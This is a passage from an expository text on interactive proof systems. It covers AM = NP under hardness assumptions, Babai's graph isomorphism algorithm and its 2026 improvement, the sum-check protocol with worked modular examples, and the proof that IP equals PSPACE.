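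A polynomial-time algorithm can produce such a list if an unproved assumption about nondeterministic circuits holds. *Hardness of Approximating Quantum Code Distance Beyond √N* (2026) defines these as circuits that accept an input x if at least one value of a second input y makes the output 1. The usual assumption is that some problem solvable in 2^(O(n)) steps requires nondeterministic circuits of size at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. A generator can then use the values of this hard problem on short inputs to compute the list of challenges. If the list failed for some pair of graphs, that failure could be used to build a circuit for the hard problem smaller than the assumption permits. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* notes that several papers published between 2002 and 2006 proved AM = NP from assumptions of this kind.

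This argument requires the public-coin protocol. Anyone, including the prover, can compute the list, so it can't be used to choose the secret coins in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's version.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does not contradict the assumption, because the new algorithms solve satisfiability faster without giving small circuits for every problem solvable in exponential time. They do not prove the assumption either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of mathematical results by an OpenAI model up to 7 October 2026, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with only logarithmic memory, but it lists no proof that AM = NP.

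If the assumption is true, graph non-isomorphism has polynomial-length certificates. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's protocol still shows that a weak verifier can check a claim for which nobody can write down a short certificate, but it is poor evidence that interaction can verify claims that have no short certificate.

### Babai's algorithm and its status in 2026

Somewhat longer certificates are already known. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) gave an algorithm that decides isomorphism in exp((log n)^(O(1))) steps, where exp(x) means e^x. This bound, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. The previous record, exp(O(√(n log n))), had stood since 1983.

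While studying the proof, Harald Helfgott found an error in the algorithm's recursive Split-or-Johnson step. Babai replaced the step in January 2017, which restored the quasi-polynomial bound. According to Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, Helfgott's detailed account of the corrected algorithm gives the explicit bound exp(O((log n)³)).

In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz lowered the bound on the running time for graph isomorphism from n^(O((log n)^2)) to n^(O(log n)). Babai's method breaks a problem into smaller ones and sometimes has to solve auxiliary problems. The new algorithm carries the information it has already found about the graph's symmetries into those auxiliary problems. If no vertex has more than d edges, the bound improves to n^(O(log d)). An earlier preprint by Du had stated the n^(O(log n)) bound for all graphs, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz give an infinite family of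 inputs on which one of the preprint's tests fails.

The three bounds grow at very different rates. If every hidden constant were 1, the exponents for a million vertices would be about 3,717 for the 1983 bound, 2,637 for Helfgott's and 191 for the new one. The real constants are different, so these figures are not estimates of running time. All three algorithms take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

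The new algorithm is deterministic, so a step-by-step record of its run on two non-isomorphic graphs is a certificate of length n^(O(log n)), which is too long for a polynomial-time verifier to read. A verifier with enough time to read it could run the algorithm itself and wouldn't need the prover.

Graph isomorphism is rarely difficult in practice, so few people comparing two actual graphs would need a prover. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) describes the problem as long known to be easy with software such as Brendan McKay's Nauty. In 1980, Babai, Erdős and Selkow gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works for almost all graphs generated by tossing a coin for each possible edge.

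### Why a short conversation probably cannot prove unsatisfiability

The hidden test relies on the fact that, when two graphs are isomorphic, a random relabelling removes every trace of which one the verifier started from. Nobody knows how to scramble logical formulas to create a similar test for unsatisfiability, and a 1987 theorem of Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos gives a reason to expect that no such method exists.

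The theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP by allowing a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all". For example, a formula has a shorter equivalent if there exists a shorter formula u such that, for all assignments v, the two formulas agree on v. Questions of this "there exists, for all" form make up the class Σ₂, and those of the "for all, there exists" form make up Π₂. These two classes are the second level of the hierarchy, and each further alternation defines the next level. Most complexity theorists believe that all the levels are different.

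Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved that if every problem in coNP is in AM, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Suppose UNSAT has an interactive proof with a fixed number of messages. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion makes the coins public, and Babai's theorem reduces the messages to two, so UNSAT would be in AM. Every problem in coNP translates into UNSAT, so all of coNP would be in AM too, and the hierarchy would collapse.

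To prove a true statement in Σ₂, such as "this formula has a shorter equivalent", Merlin can first send the shorter formula u. The remaining claim, that the two formulas agree on all assignments v, is in coNP, so by assumption Merlin can prove it in two more messages. The three messages can be reduced to two, so all of Σ₂ is in AM.

AM lies inside Π₂ because, in the version of a protocol where an honest Merlin always succeeds, a claim is true exactly when for all of Arthur's challenges there exists a valid reply. Σ₂ therefore lies inside Π₂, and exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion, so the two classes are equal. A question that begins "there exists, for all" can then be rewritten to begin "for all, there exists". In a question with more alternations, this puts two quantifiers of the same kind next to each other, and the two merge. Repeating the step reduces every higher level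 of the hierarchy to the second.

The theorem also bears on the difficulty of graph isomorphism. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, UNSAT could be translated into graph non-isomorphism, and the protocol for graphs would prove unsatisfiability in two messages. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that graph isomorphism cannot be NP-complete unless the hierarchy collapses. Babai's algorithm is further evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. If it were, the algorithm could be used to solve satisfiability in quasi-polynomial time, which would refute the exponential-time hypothesis.

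An interactive proof of UNSAT can avoid the collapse if the number of messages grows with the size of the formula, because Babai's reduction to two messages works only when that number is fixed. The hardness assumptions behind AM = NP do not rule out such a proof either.

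## Proving that a formula has no solution by checking polynomials at random points

In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof that can show a formula is unsatisfiable, using a number of rounds that grows with the size of the problem. Few specialists had expected this, because theoretical computer scientists generally believed that IP was not much larger than NP (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*). Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, dates the discovery to 11 December and the e-mail announcing it to two days later.

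The original protocol verifies the permanent of a matrix. Babai and Fortnow, and also Adi Shamir, then adapted the method to logical formulas, and that version is easier to follow. The method, now called the sum-check protocol, lets a prover prove how many assignments satisfy a formula. If that number is 0, the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

A logical formula can be turned into a polynomial, a step called arithmetisation, by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. "x or y" means that x and y are not both false, so it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. Applying these rules to the whole formula produces a polynomial g that equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other assignment. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore the sum of g(b₁, …, bₙ) over all 2ⁿ ways of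 setting the b's to 0 or 1.

Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x) and (not y).

It is unsatisfiable, because the last two clauses make both variables false and the first requires one of them to be true. Its polynomial is

g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y),

which is 0 at all four assignments.

Unlike the formula, the polynomial g has a value at points such as x = 3, y = 5. These extra values have no logical meaning, but the protocol depends on them. The verifier can compute any one of them quickly if it leaves g in factored form. Multiplying out the brackets could produce exponentially many terms.

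The degree of g in a variable is the highest power of that variable that would appear if someone multiplied out the brackets. It is at most the number of times the variable occurs in the formula, which is two for both x and y here.

The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The numbers 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field, where addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by 0) follow the usual rules.

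For a formula with n variables, p must be larger than 2ⁿ. For example, the formula (x or y) has three satisfying assignments, and 3 is 0 modulo 3, so a verifier working modulo 3 would accept a correct calculation as proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The number of satisfying assignments is never more than 2ⁿ, so unless it is zero, it cannot be 0 modulo a larger prime. Such a prime needs only about n + 1 binary digits, so the arithmetic still takes polynomial time. In Lund and colleagues' protocol, the prover supplies the prime and a short proof that it is prime.

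### The rounds

The prover starts by claiming that the sum of g over all 0/1 inputs is some number c. The first round then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) in one variable. It claims that s(X) is the sum of g(X, b₂, …, bₙ) over all 0/1 values of b₂ to bₙ.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of s is no higher than the degree of g in its first variable, and that s(0) + s(1) = c. If either check fails, it rejects.
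3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from the field and sends it to the prover. The prover must now show that the sum of g(r₁, b₂, …, bₙ) is s(r₁).

The new claim has the same form as the old one but with one fewer variable. Each later round handles the next variable in the same way, starting with b₂. After n rounds, every variable has a random value and no sum remains. The final claim is that g(r₁, …, rₙ) equals a certain number, which the verifier checks by evaluating g once.

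If the prover is honest, s(0) is the number of satisfying assignments in which the first variable is false, and s(1) is the number in which it is true. The verifier replaces these two claims with one by choosing a random point in a large field. If either of the original claims was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. If the verifier checked both counts instead, the number of claims would double with each variable and reach 2ⁿ. If it tossed a coin and checked only one, it could easily miss an error. When the prover's count is wrong because of a single assignment, the verifier would have to pick the half containing that assignment every time, which happens with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

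### An honest run

The prover claims that the example formula has no satisfying assignments, and both parties work modulo 17. For the first message the prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1). The first is X(1 − X), and the second is 0 because of the factor 1 − y. The message is therefore

s₁(X) = X − X².

The verifier computes s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 0 = 0, which matches the claim. It then picks r₁ = 3 and computes s₁(3) = 3 − 9 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. The prover must now show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 11.

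For the second message, the prover substitutes 3 for x in g:

s₂(Y) = (3 − 2Y)(−2)(1 − Y) = −6 + 10Y − 4Y².

The verifier finds s₂(0) = −6 and s₂(1) = 0, which add up to −6, or 11 modulo 17, as required. It then picks r₂ = 5 and computes s₂(5) = −6 + 50 − 100 = −56, which is 12 modulo 17.

Finally, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at the two random numbers and gets g(3, 5) = (3 + 5 − 15)(−2)(−4) = −56, which is again 12, so it accepts. An honest prover always passes, because each of its messages is the true polynomial and every check is an identity.

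For the last step, the verifier needs the whole formula in writing. It could not evaluate g if part of the formula stood for a human judgement, because a person can call a statement true or false but cannot give its value at 3. In other applications, the verifier lacks some of the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, uses sum-check to prove how a language model was trained. The final polynomial depends on tables that the verifier cannot evaluate unaided, so the run ends with claims about those tables that still need proof.

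### A dishonest run

Now suppose the formula is (x or y), which has three satisfying assignments, and a dishonest prover claims that it has none. The polynomial is g(x, y) = x + y − xy, with degree 1 in each variable. The true first message would be

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1,

but its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the verifier would reject it at once. To get past the check, the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2X − 1, whose values −1 and 1 add up to 0.

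The two polynomials, 2X − 1 and X + 1, agree only at X = 2. If the verifier picks r₁ = 2, both give 3, and the remaining claim, that g(2, 0) + g(2, 1) = 3, is true. The prover can then answer truthfully and win. The chance of this is 1 in 17.

Suppose instead that the verifier picks 3. The prover's polynomial gives 5, but the true sum g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) is 4, so the prover has another false claim to defend. The true second message, 3 − 2Y, would fail the check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, not 5. The prover might send 3 − Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 2. This agrees with the true polynomial only at Y = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover's polynomial gives −2, or 15 modulo 17, but the verifier calculates g(3, 5) = 3 + 5 − 15 = −7, or 10 modulo 17, and rejects because the values differ.

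Any false polynomial the prover sends has at most a 1 in 17 chance of agreeing with the true one at the random point. The prover's best overall chance of success is therefore 1 − (16/17)², or about 11.4 per cent.

### How often a false claim survives

The same reasoning gives a bound for any formula. Suppose the prover's initial claim is false but the verifier accepts. The verifier checks the last claim directly, so that claim must be true. So in some round, a false claim was replaced by a true one.

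Let s be the true polynomial in that round and h the one the prover sent. Because the claim at the start of the round was false, h(0) + h(1) differs from s(0) + s(1), so h and s are different. The claim became true only because h(r) = s(r) at the random point r, so r is a root of the nonzero polynomial h − s. If h and s have degree at most d, so does their difference.

A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots in a field, because each root r lets us divide out a factor X − r, and dividing out a factor lowers the degree by one. The random point is therefore a root with probability at most d/p. Adding up this probability over n rounds gives

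soundness error ≤ nd/p.

For the formula (x or y) this is 2/17, or 11.8 per cent, slightly above the exact figure.

The argument holds however much computing power the prover has, because no amount of computation can give a polynomial more roots than its degree. Researchers have also checked the proof of the sum-check protocol's soundness by computer, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on that formal proof.

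The modulus has to be prime for the root-counting step to work. Modulo 8, the polynomial X² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots: 1, 3, 5 and 7.

The verifier's degree check matters just as much. Without it, the dishonest prover could have sent 3X¹⁶ + X − 2 instead of 2X − 1. Modulo 17, X¹⁶ equals 1 for every X except 0, so this polynomial agrees with the true message X + 1 everywhere except at 0. Its values at 0 and 1 are −2 and 2, which add to the false count of 0. The prover would escape in the first round with probability 16/17.

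Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each occurring at most 20 times, and the prime p lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. The probability of error is then below 2,000/2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷, so the verifier doesn't need to repeat the protocol. In each of 100 rounds, the prover sends at most 21 coefficients of 101 bits each, for a total of at most about 27 kilobytes.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the root-counting fact to several variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables, counting repeats, multiplied together in any one term. By the lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree D is 0 at a random point with probability at most D/p. This is why Arthur, in the earlier MA proof, can compare two recipes for a polynomial by trying them on random inputs.

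The verifier cannot use the lemma to test unsatisfiability by evaluating g at one random point, because the polynomial of an unsatisfiable formula is 0 at every 0/1 assignment but is usually not the zero polynomial. In the honest run, g(3, 5) was 12. The verifier must check whether the values at 0/1 inputs add up to 0, and it needs the rounds to connect that sum to the value at a random point.

### Why a written certificate cannot replace the conversation

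A false written proof can contain a single error. For example, a list of all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to a formula might have "fails" marked next to each one, even though one of them satisfies the formula. A reader who checks a random line will almost certainly miss the error.

In the sum-check protocol, if the prover miscounts by even one, its first polynomial must be false. A false polynomial of low degree differs from the true one at almost every point of the field, so choosing a random point almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. To defend that claim, it must send another false polynomial, and so on until it reaches a claim about a single value of g, which the verifier can compute.

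The random numbers do not have to be secret, unlike the coin in the first graph protocol. The verifier announces each number as soon as it picks it, but it must first receive the prover's polynomial for that round. If the dishonest prover had known that r₁ would be 3, it could have sent 5X + 6. Modulo 17, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 11, which add up to 0, and its value at 3 is 4, the true sum, so the prover could have answered truthfully in every later round.

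A written record of a run is not a certificate, because whoever wrote it could have chosen the "random" numbers first and fitted the polynomials to them. The prover could rule out this trick by writing down its replies to every possible sequence of random numbers, but the document would be exponentially long, because the first number alone has more than 2ⁿ possible values.

No one knows how to compress the conversation into a fixed number of messages, and doing so would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Lund and colleagues believed their interactive proof was the first that appears to need an unbounded number of rounds.

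A single message would be enough if circuits of polynomial size could compute permanents. The prover could send such a circuit, and the verifier could use the circuit to compute the answers that the prover would otherwise give. This would be an MA proof, which anyone could check years later with fresh coin flips. The verifier would not have to trust the circuit, because the protocol catches false answers from any source. The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not rule out such circuits, because it covers only algebraic circuits.

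### What the honest prover has to compute

The verifier's work is polynomial only because the prover does the exponential part. In round i, the prover has to find a polynomial of degree at most d. It can do so by computing d + 1 of the polynomial's values, each a sum of 2^(n−i) terms. Over all the rounds, this direct method evaluates g fewer than (d + 1)·2ⁿ times, which is about 2.7 × 10³¹ evaluations for the formula with 100 variables.

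The prover also has to solve a harder kind of problem than deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, because the protocol requires exact sums rather than a yes/no answer. Although every count in the honest run was 0, the prover still had to send X − X² and then a polynomial whose values added up to 11.

The class #P ("sharp P") consists of problems that ask how many certificates an instance has, and counting satisfying assignments is among the hardest of them. Seinosuke Toda had shown that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for such counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. A prover that can count can therefore prove any claim in the hierarchy, which covers far more than unsatisfiability. Within two weeks of the announcement, Shamir had extended the method to quantified Boolean formulas.

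Lund and colleagues left open whether a weaker prover would suffice for UNSAT, in particular one that can only decide whether formulas are satisfiable. Babai asked more broadly whether any prover within the polynomial hierarchy would suffice. For graph non-isomorphism, the prover needs only an oracle for graph isomorphism.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis affects how much computation the prover needs, because OpenAI's algorithm counts satisfying assignments as well as detecting them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another counting algorithm for formulas with three variables per clause, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of this algorithm without human input.

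These results do not immediately provide a subexponential prover. After the first round, the prover must sum a polynomial in which some variables have values such as 3, but the theorems are about ordinary satisfying assignments. One can translate such a sum back into a count for a new formula, but the translation adds variables and may cancel the speedup. By Szeider's calculation, the amount of computation needed in practice hasn't changed either.

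### Using a doubtful program as the prover

The original protocol for permanents has a more practical use, because its prover only answers questions about permanents. If a matrix of 0s and 1s records which of N workers can do which of N jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do. Lund and colleagues point out that someone who has a program for computing permanents, but doubts that it is correct, can run the protocol with the program as the prover. The user then learns, with high confidence, either that the program's answer for the matrix being checked is right or that the program gives a wrong answer for some matrix.

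The protocol first replaces a claim about one matrix with claims about several smaller ones, obtained by deleting a row and a column. It then merges these claims two at a time. For two matrices C and D of size r × r, the permanent of C + a(D − C) is a polynomial in a of degree at most r. It equals the permanent of C at a = 0 and of D at a = 1. The verifier obtains this polynomial from the program's answers, checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims, and keeps only the claim about a random value of a. If either claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. After N − 1 rounds of deleting and merging, the remaining matrix has a single entry, which is its permanent, so the verifier can check the last claim directly.

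Richard Lipton showed that polynomials can correct a program that computes permanents but is wrong on a small fraction of matrices. As Babai explains, to find the permanent of an n × n matrix A, you pick a random matrix B and run the program on A + B, A + 2B, ..., A + (n + 1)B. Each of these matrices is random on its own, so the program probably gets all of them right if it errs on fewer than one matrix in n². The n + 1 answers determine a polynomial of degree n, whose value at 0 is the permanent of A. The method works even if the program fails on A itself.

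## How one prover reaches all of PSPACE

A prover can use the sum-check protocol to prove any claim in the polynomial hierarchy. On 26 December 1989 Shamir e-mailed colleagues a proof that a modified version of the protocol covers every problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cannot verify anything outside PSPACE, so IP, the class of problems they can verify, equals PSPACE. According to *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), this means that a polynomial-time verifier that can flip coins and ask questions can check exactly those proofs that a machine with polynomial memory can generate.

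### Why interactive proofs stay within PSPACE

An algorithm can decide any problem in IP by calculating how often the best possible prover would convince the verifier. Suppose first that the verifier's coins are public. All the possible conversations about one instance then form a tree, in which each branch adds a message and each leaf is a finished conversation. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, gives every point of this tree a value, working back from the leaves:

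- A leaf is worth 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
- Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average over the branches, because its coins choose between them.
- Where the prover speaks next, the value is the maximum over the branches, because the best prover chooses the best one.

The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. It is at least 2/3 if the right answer is "yes" and at most 1/3 if it is "no".

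In the earlier example, the prover falsely claims that (x or y) has no satisfying assignments, and the verifier checks this modulo 17. If the claim is still false after the first round, the prover wins for only one of the 17 values of r₂, so that part of the tree has value 1/17. If r₁ makes the claim true, the prover always wins, and that part has value 1. Only one of the 17 values of r₁ makes the claim true, so the average is (1 + 16/17)/17 = 33/289, the 11.4 per cent calculated before.

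The tree for a conversation of ten 100-bit messages has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves, but the algorithm can visit them one at a time. It stores only the current conversation and a running average or maximum for each level, which takes a few kilobytes. The calculation takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

If the verifier's coins are private, the algorithm also has to go through all the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far. It uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next message from the verifier and, at a leaf, the probability that the verifier accepts. This also takes only polynomial memory.

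A prover can use the same calculation to choose its messages, so a prover with polynomial memory does just as well as any other. This half of the theorem was known before 1989. According to O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem*, it is usually credited to Paul Feldman in 1986, though some authors cite Christos Papadimitriou's 1983 paper on "games against nature", in which the opponent moves at random.

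### Why quantified formulas capture PSPACE

The other half of the theorem needs a protocol for only one problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. Lyuu (2006) credits the completeness result to Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer in 1973.

A computation that uses S bits of memory has at most 2^S possible snapshots, where a snapshot is the full contents of its memory at one moment. If a snapshot repeats, the computation is in a loop, so any computation that halts does so within 2^S steps. Cook and Levin's method would describe every step separately, so its formula would be exponentially long.

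Quantifiers allow a much shorter description. The computation gets from snapshot A to snapshot B within 2^k steps if there exists a halfway snapshot M such that it gets from A to M within 2^(k−1) steps, and from M to B within 2^(k−1) steps. Writing out both of these shorter claims would double the formula at every halving. Stockmeyer and Meyer's translation instead uses "for all" to state them together:

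for all snapshots C and D, if (C, D) is either (A, M) or (M, B), then the computation gets from C to D within 2^(k−1) steps.

This contains only one copy of the shorter claim. After S halvings the claim concerns a single step, which an ordinary formula can describe. Each halving adds a number of symbols roughly proportional to S, so S halvings add about S² in all.

One problem that translates in this way is checking the safety of a system of state machines that run at the same time. The claim might be that no sequence of events leads the system into a forbidden state. If such a sequence exists, even the shortest one could be exponentially long.

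### Turning quantifiers into arithmetic

The protocol converts the part of the formula after the quantifiers into a polynomial, as in sum-check. It then treats each quantifier as an operation on polynomials. "For all x" means that the formula holds for x = 0 and for x = 1, so it becomes a product. "There exists x" means that it holds for at least one of them, so it becomes the arithmetic version of "or":

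- for all x: g(0) · g(1)
- there exists x: 1 − (1 − g(0))(1 − g(1))

Take "for all x there exists y such that exactly one of x and y is true". The polynomial x + y − 2xy is 1 if exactly one of the variables is 1, and 0 at the other two assignments. The inner quantifier comes first. Setting y to 0 gives x, and setting y to 1 gives 1 − x, so "there exists y" produces

1 − (1 − x)(1 − (1 − x)) = 1 − x + x².

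This is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, since a suitable y exists for each. The quantifier "for all x" multiplies the two values and gives 1, so the formula is true.

With the quantifiers in the opposite order, "for all x" is evaluated first and gives y(1 − y). This is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so "there exists y" gives 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0, and the formula is false.

The prover can't simply remove the quantifiers one at a time, as it removes variables in sum-check, because the degrees grow too fast. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, calls this approach obvious but flawed. For example, the polynomial x + y − 2xy has degree 1 in x, but the quantifier over y turns it into 1 − x + x², which has degree 2, because it multiplies two polynomials in x. Every further quantifier can double the degree again. Sum-check avoids this because adding two polynomials doesn't raise the degree.

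For a formula with n variables and m clauses of three variables each, Katz estimates that the polynomial's degree can reach 2ⁿ · 3m. With 100 variables, neither party could read or write all the coefficients. Soundness would also fail, because it depends on a low degree.

### Keeping the degree small

The quantifiers use a polynomial's values only at 0 and 1, where x², x³ and every higher power equal x. The protocol can therefore replace any polynomial p(x) with the straight line through its values at those two points:

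x·p(1) + (1 − x)·p(0).

This step is called linearisation. The polynomial 1 − x + x² equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its line is the constant 1. With several variables, each step linearises one and leaves the others unchanged. Linearising x⁵y⁴ + x⁶ + x⁷y in x and then in y gives 2xy + x.

The protocol linearises every remaining variable after each quantifier. The next quantifier can then raise the degree in each variable from 1 to at most 2, and linearising again brings it back to 1.

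Alexander Shen introduced this step in 1992 to simplify Shamir's proof. According to Babai, Shamir had originally rewritten the formula, giving variables new names as they passed each "for all" so that no variable passed more than two. This kept the degrees low but could square the length of the formula.

Shamir also used a plain sum for "there exists", so the value of a true formula could be any positive number up to about 2^(2ⁿ). The prover first had to name a prime that did not divide this number, since otherwise the value would be 0 modulo the prime and the formula would appear false. In the version with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), the final value is always 0 or 1, so any prime works.

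### A run of the protocol

The prover claims that the example formula has value 1, and both parties work modulo 17. They remove the operations from the outside in: first "for all x", then the linearisation of x, then "there exists y". The polynomial x + y − 2xy needs no linearisation because it already has degree 1 in each variable.

1. To remove "for all x", the prover sends the polynomial to which that quantifier applies. Here it is the constant s(X) = 1. The verifier checks that s(0) · s(1) = 1, picks x = 3 at random, and computes s(3) = 1.
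2. The remaining claim is that a linearised polynomial has the value 1 at x = 3. The prover sends the polynomial as it was before linearisation, p(X) = 1 − X + X². The verifier checks that 3·p(1) + (1 − 3)·p(0) = 3 − 2 = 1. It then picks a new value, x = 5, and computes p(5) = 21, which is 4 modulo 17.
3. To remove "there exists y", the prover substitutes 5 for x and sends h(Y) = 5 − 9Y. The verifier finds h(0) = 5 and h(1) = −4, and checks that 1 − (1 − 5)(1 + 4) = 21, which is again 4. It picks y = 6 and computes h(6) = −49, which is 2 modulo 17.

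No operations remain, so the verifier evaluates x + y − 2xy at x = 5 and y = 6. It gets 5 + 6 − 60 = −49, which matches, so it accepts.

In the second round the verifier discards x = 3 and picks a new value, because the prover already knew the 3 when it chose p. It could have sent a false polynomial that passed the check and still had the right value at 3. It cannot do this for a number the verifier picks afterwards.

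As in sum-check, a false claim turns into a true one in a given round with probability at most d/q, where d is the degree of the polynomial and q is the prime. Katz adds up these probabilities for a formula with n variables and m clauses:

| Operation | Number of rounds | Degree at most | Contribution to the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantifiers | n | 1 | n/q |
| Linearisations of the original polynomial | n | 3m | 3mn/q |
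| All other linearisations | n(n − 1)/2 | 2 | n(n − 1)/q |

The total is (3mn + n²)/q. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds, and a false formula passes with probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### The discovery and why it surprised the field

Babai was among the researchers who expected IP to be small. O'Donnell reports that Babai had conjectured that IP equals AM, which would mean that a long conversation could prove no more than a single challenge and reply.

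Researchers also had a technical reason for pessimism. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. A proof technique relativises if it stays valid whatever oracle the parties share. Almost every technique then in use relativised, and no technique that does so could prove that IP contains coNP. With John Rompel, Fortnow and Sipser extended the obstacle to interactive proofs with several provers who cannot talk to each other. Babai called this result an "emotional barrier".

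On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan sent an e-mail showing that several provers could prove the value of a permanent. Fortnow recalls this in *Breaking Walls* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, as the first theorem to contradict the prediction of a published oracle result. The same oracle had ruled out proofs with one prover as well as with several, so its failure for several suggested that it might also fail for one. At the time, nobody knew whether several provers could prove more than one prover could, as Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog.

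Fortnow, then in his first year as an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a single-prover version with Howard Karloff and the student Carsten Lund. Fortnow remembers Lund coming into his office to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work, when in fact it did. They added Nisan as a co-author when they announced the result.

The obvious next target was PSPACE, because everyone knew that IP could not be larger. Babai thought that perhaps more than a dozen people started trying to prove the two equal, all aware that the first e-mail announcing a proof would end the race. Shamir was the first to announce a proof that IP equals PSPACE.

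### What becomes provable

An algorithm with polynomial memory can reverse its answer just before it halts, so swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in PSPACE gives another problem in PSPACE. Because IP equals PSPACE, the same is true of IP. If a protocol exists for proving the "yes" answers to a question, one also exists for proving the "no" answers. Whether this was true in general was still an open question when Lund and colleagues announced their protocol, and Babai lists it among the more modest questions that their work raised.

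For a quantified formula, the second protocol is easy to find because the prover can run the same protocol on the formula's negation. For example, "for all x there exists y such that φ" is false exactly when "there exists x such that for all y, not φ" is true.

The protocol also uses public coins, and an honest prover always succeeds. Any interactive proof can be put into this form by translating its claim into a quantified formula. Babai points out that this gives another proof that private coins add no power, without using Goldwasser and Sipser's hashing.

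The theorem also applies to games of strategy. Suppose a prover claims that White can force checkmate within 50 moves from some chess position. In the corresponding formula, "there exists" ranges over White's moves and "for all" over Black's. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁷ lines of play, far too many to search. If the verifier played Black against the prover and lost, that would prove little, because a stronger player might have escaped. In the protocol, the verifier picks random field elements instead of Black's moves, and its chance of catching a false claim doesn't depend on how well it plays chess.

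The verifier learns that a winning strategy exists but not what the strategy is. To play the game as White, it can ask the prover for a move and then for a proof that the new position is still winning, and repeat this at every turn.

The method works for any family of games in which play ends after a polynomial number of moves and the verifier can check the rules and the result in polynomial time. Without the limit on moves, a game on an n × n board may last exponentially many moves, and the formula would be too long to write down.

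### What the prover and the verifier need

The honest prover's task is as hard as deciding the claims it proves. In the usual construction, the prover works through the formula's whole truth table, which takes polynomial memory but exponential time. No protocol for all of PSPACE can use a polynomial-time prover unless PSPACE problems are much easier than theorists believe. If such a prover existed, anyone could run both the prover and the verifier in polynomial time and decide the problem without help.

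Even for easier claims, proving an answer with Shamir's protocol can take far more work than finding it. Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* that the protocol's prover is inefficient even when it only has to prove the result of a polynomial-time quantum computation.

On many practical formulas, the prover can do much better. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a prover built on binary decision diagrams, which compress a truth table by storing repeated parts once. Solvers already use these diagrams to evaluate quantified formulas. Couillard and colleagues found that each finished diagram represents a linearised polynomial, and that the intermediate stages of building it represent the polynomials before linearisation. A solver that keeps these stages can therefore answer the verifier's questions with extra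 work proportional to the work of evaluating the formula.

In experiments, this prover was competitive with leading solvers that supply no proof. The verifier's running time was negligible, and the probability of error was at most 10⁻¹⁰. However, the method depends on the diagrams staying small, and for some formulas they grow exponentially.

As in sum-check, the verifier needs the whole claim as an explicit formula. An oracle answers only questions written in zeros and ones, so it provides no polynomial to evaluate at other numbers. This is why the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise and could succeed despite Fortnow and Sipser's oracle. Bouland and colleagues later constructed an oracle relative to which interactive proofs fail even for a problem that a quantum computer solves with a few questions to the oracle.

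## Replacing the verifier's coins with an opponent

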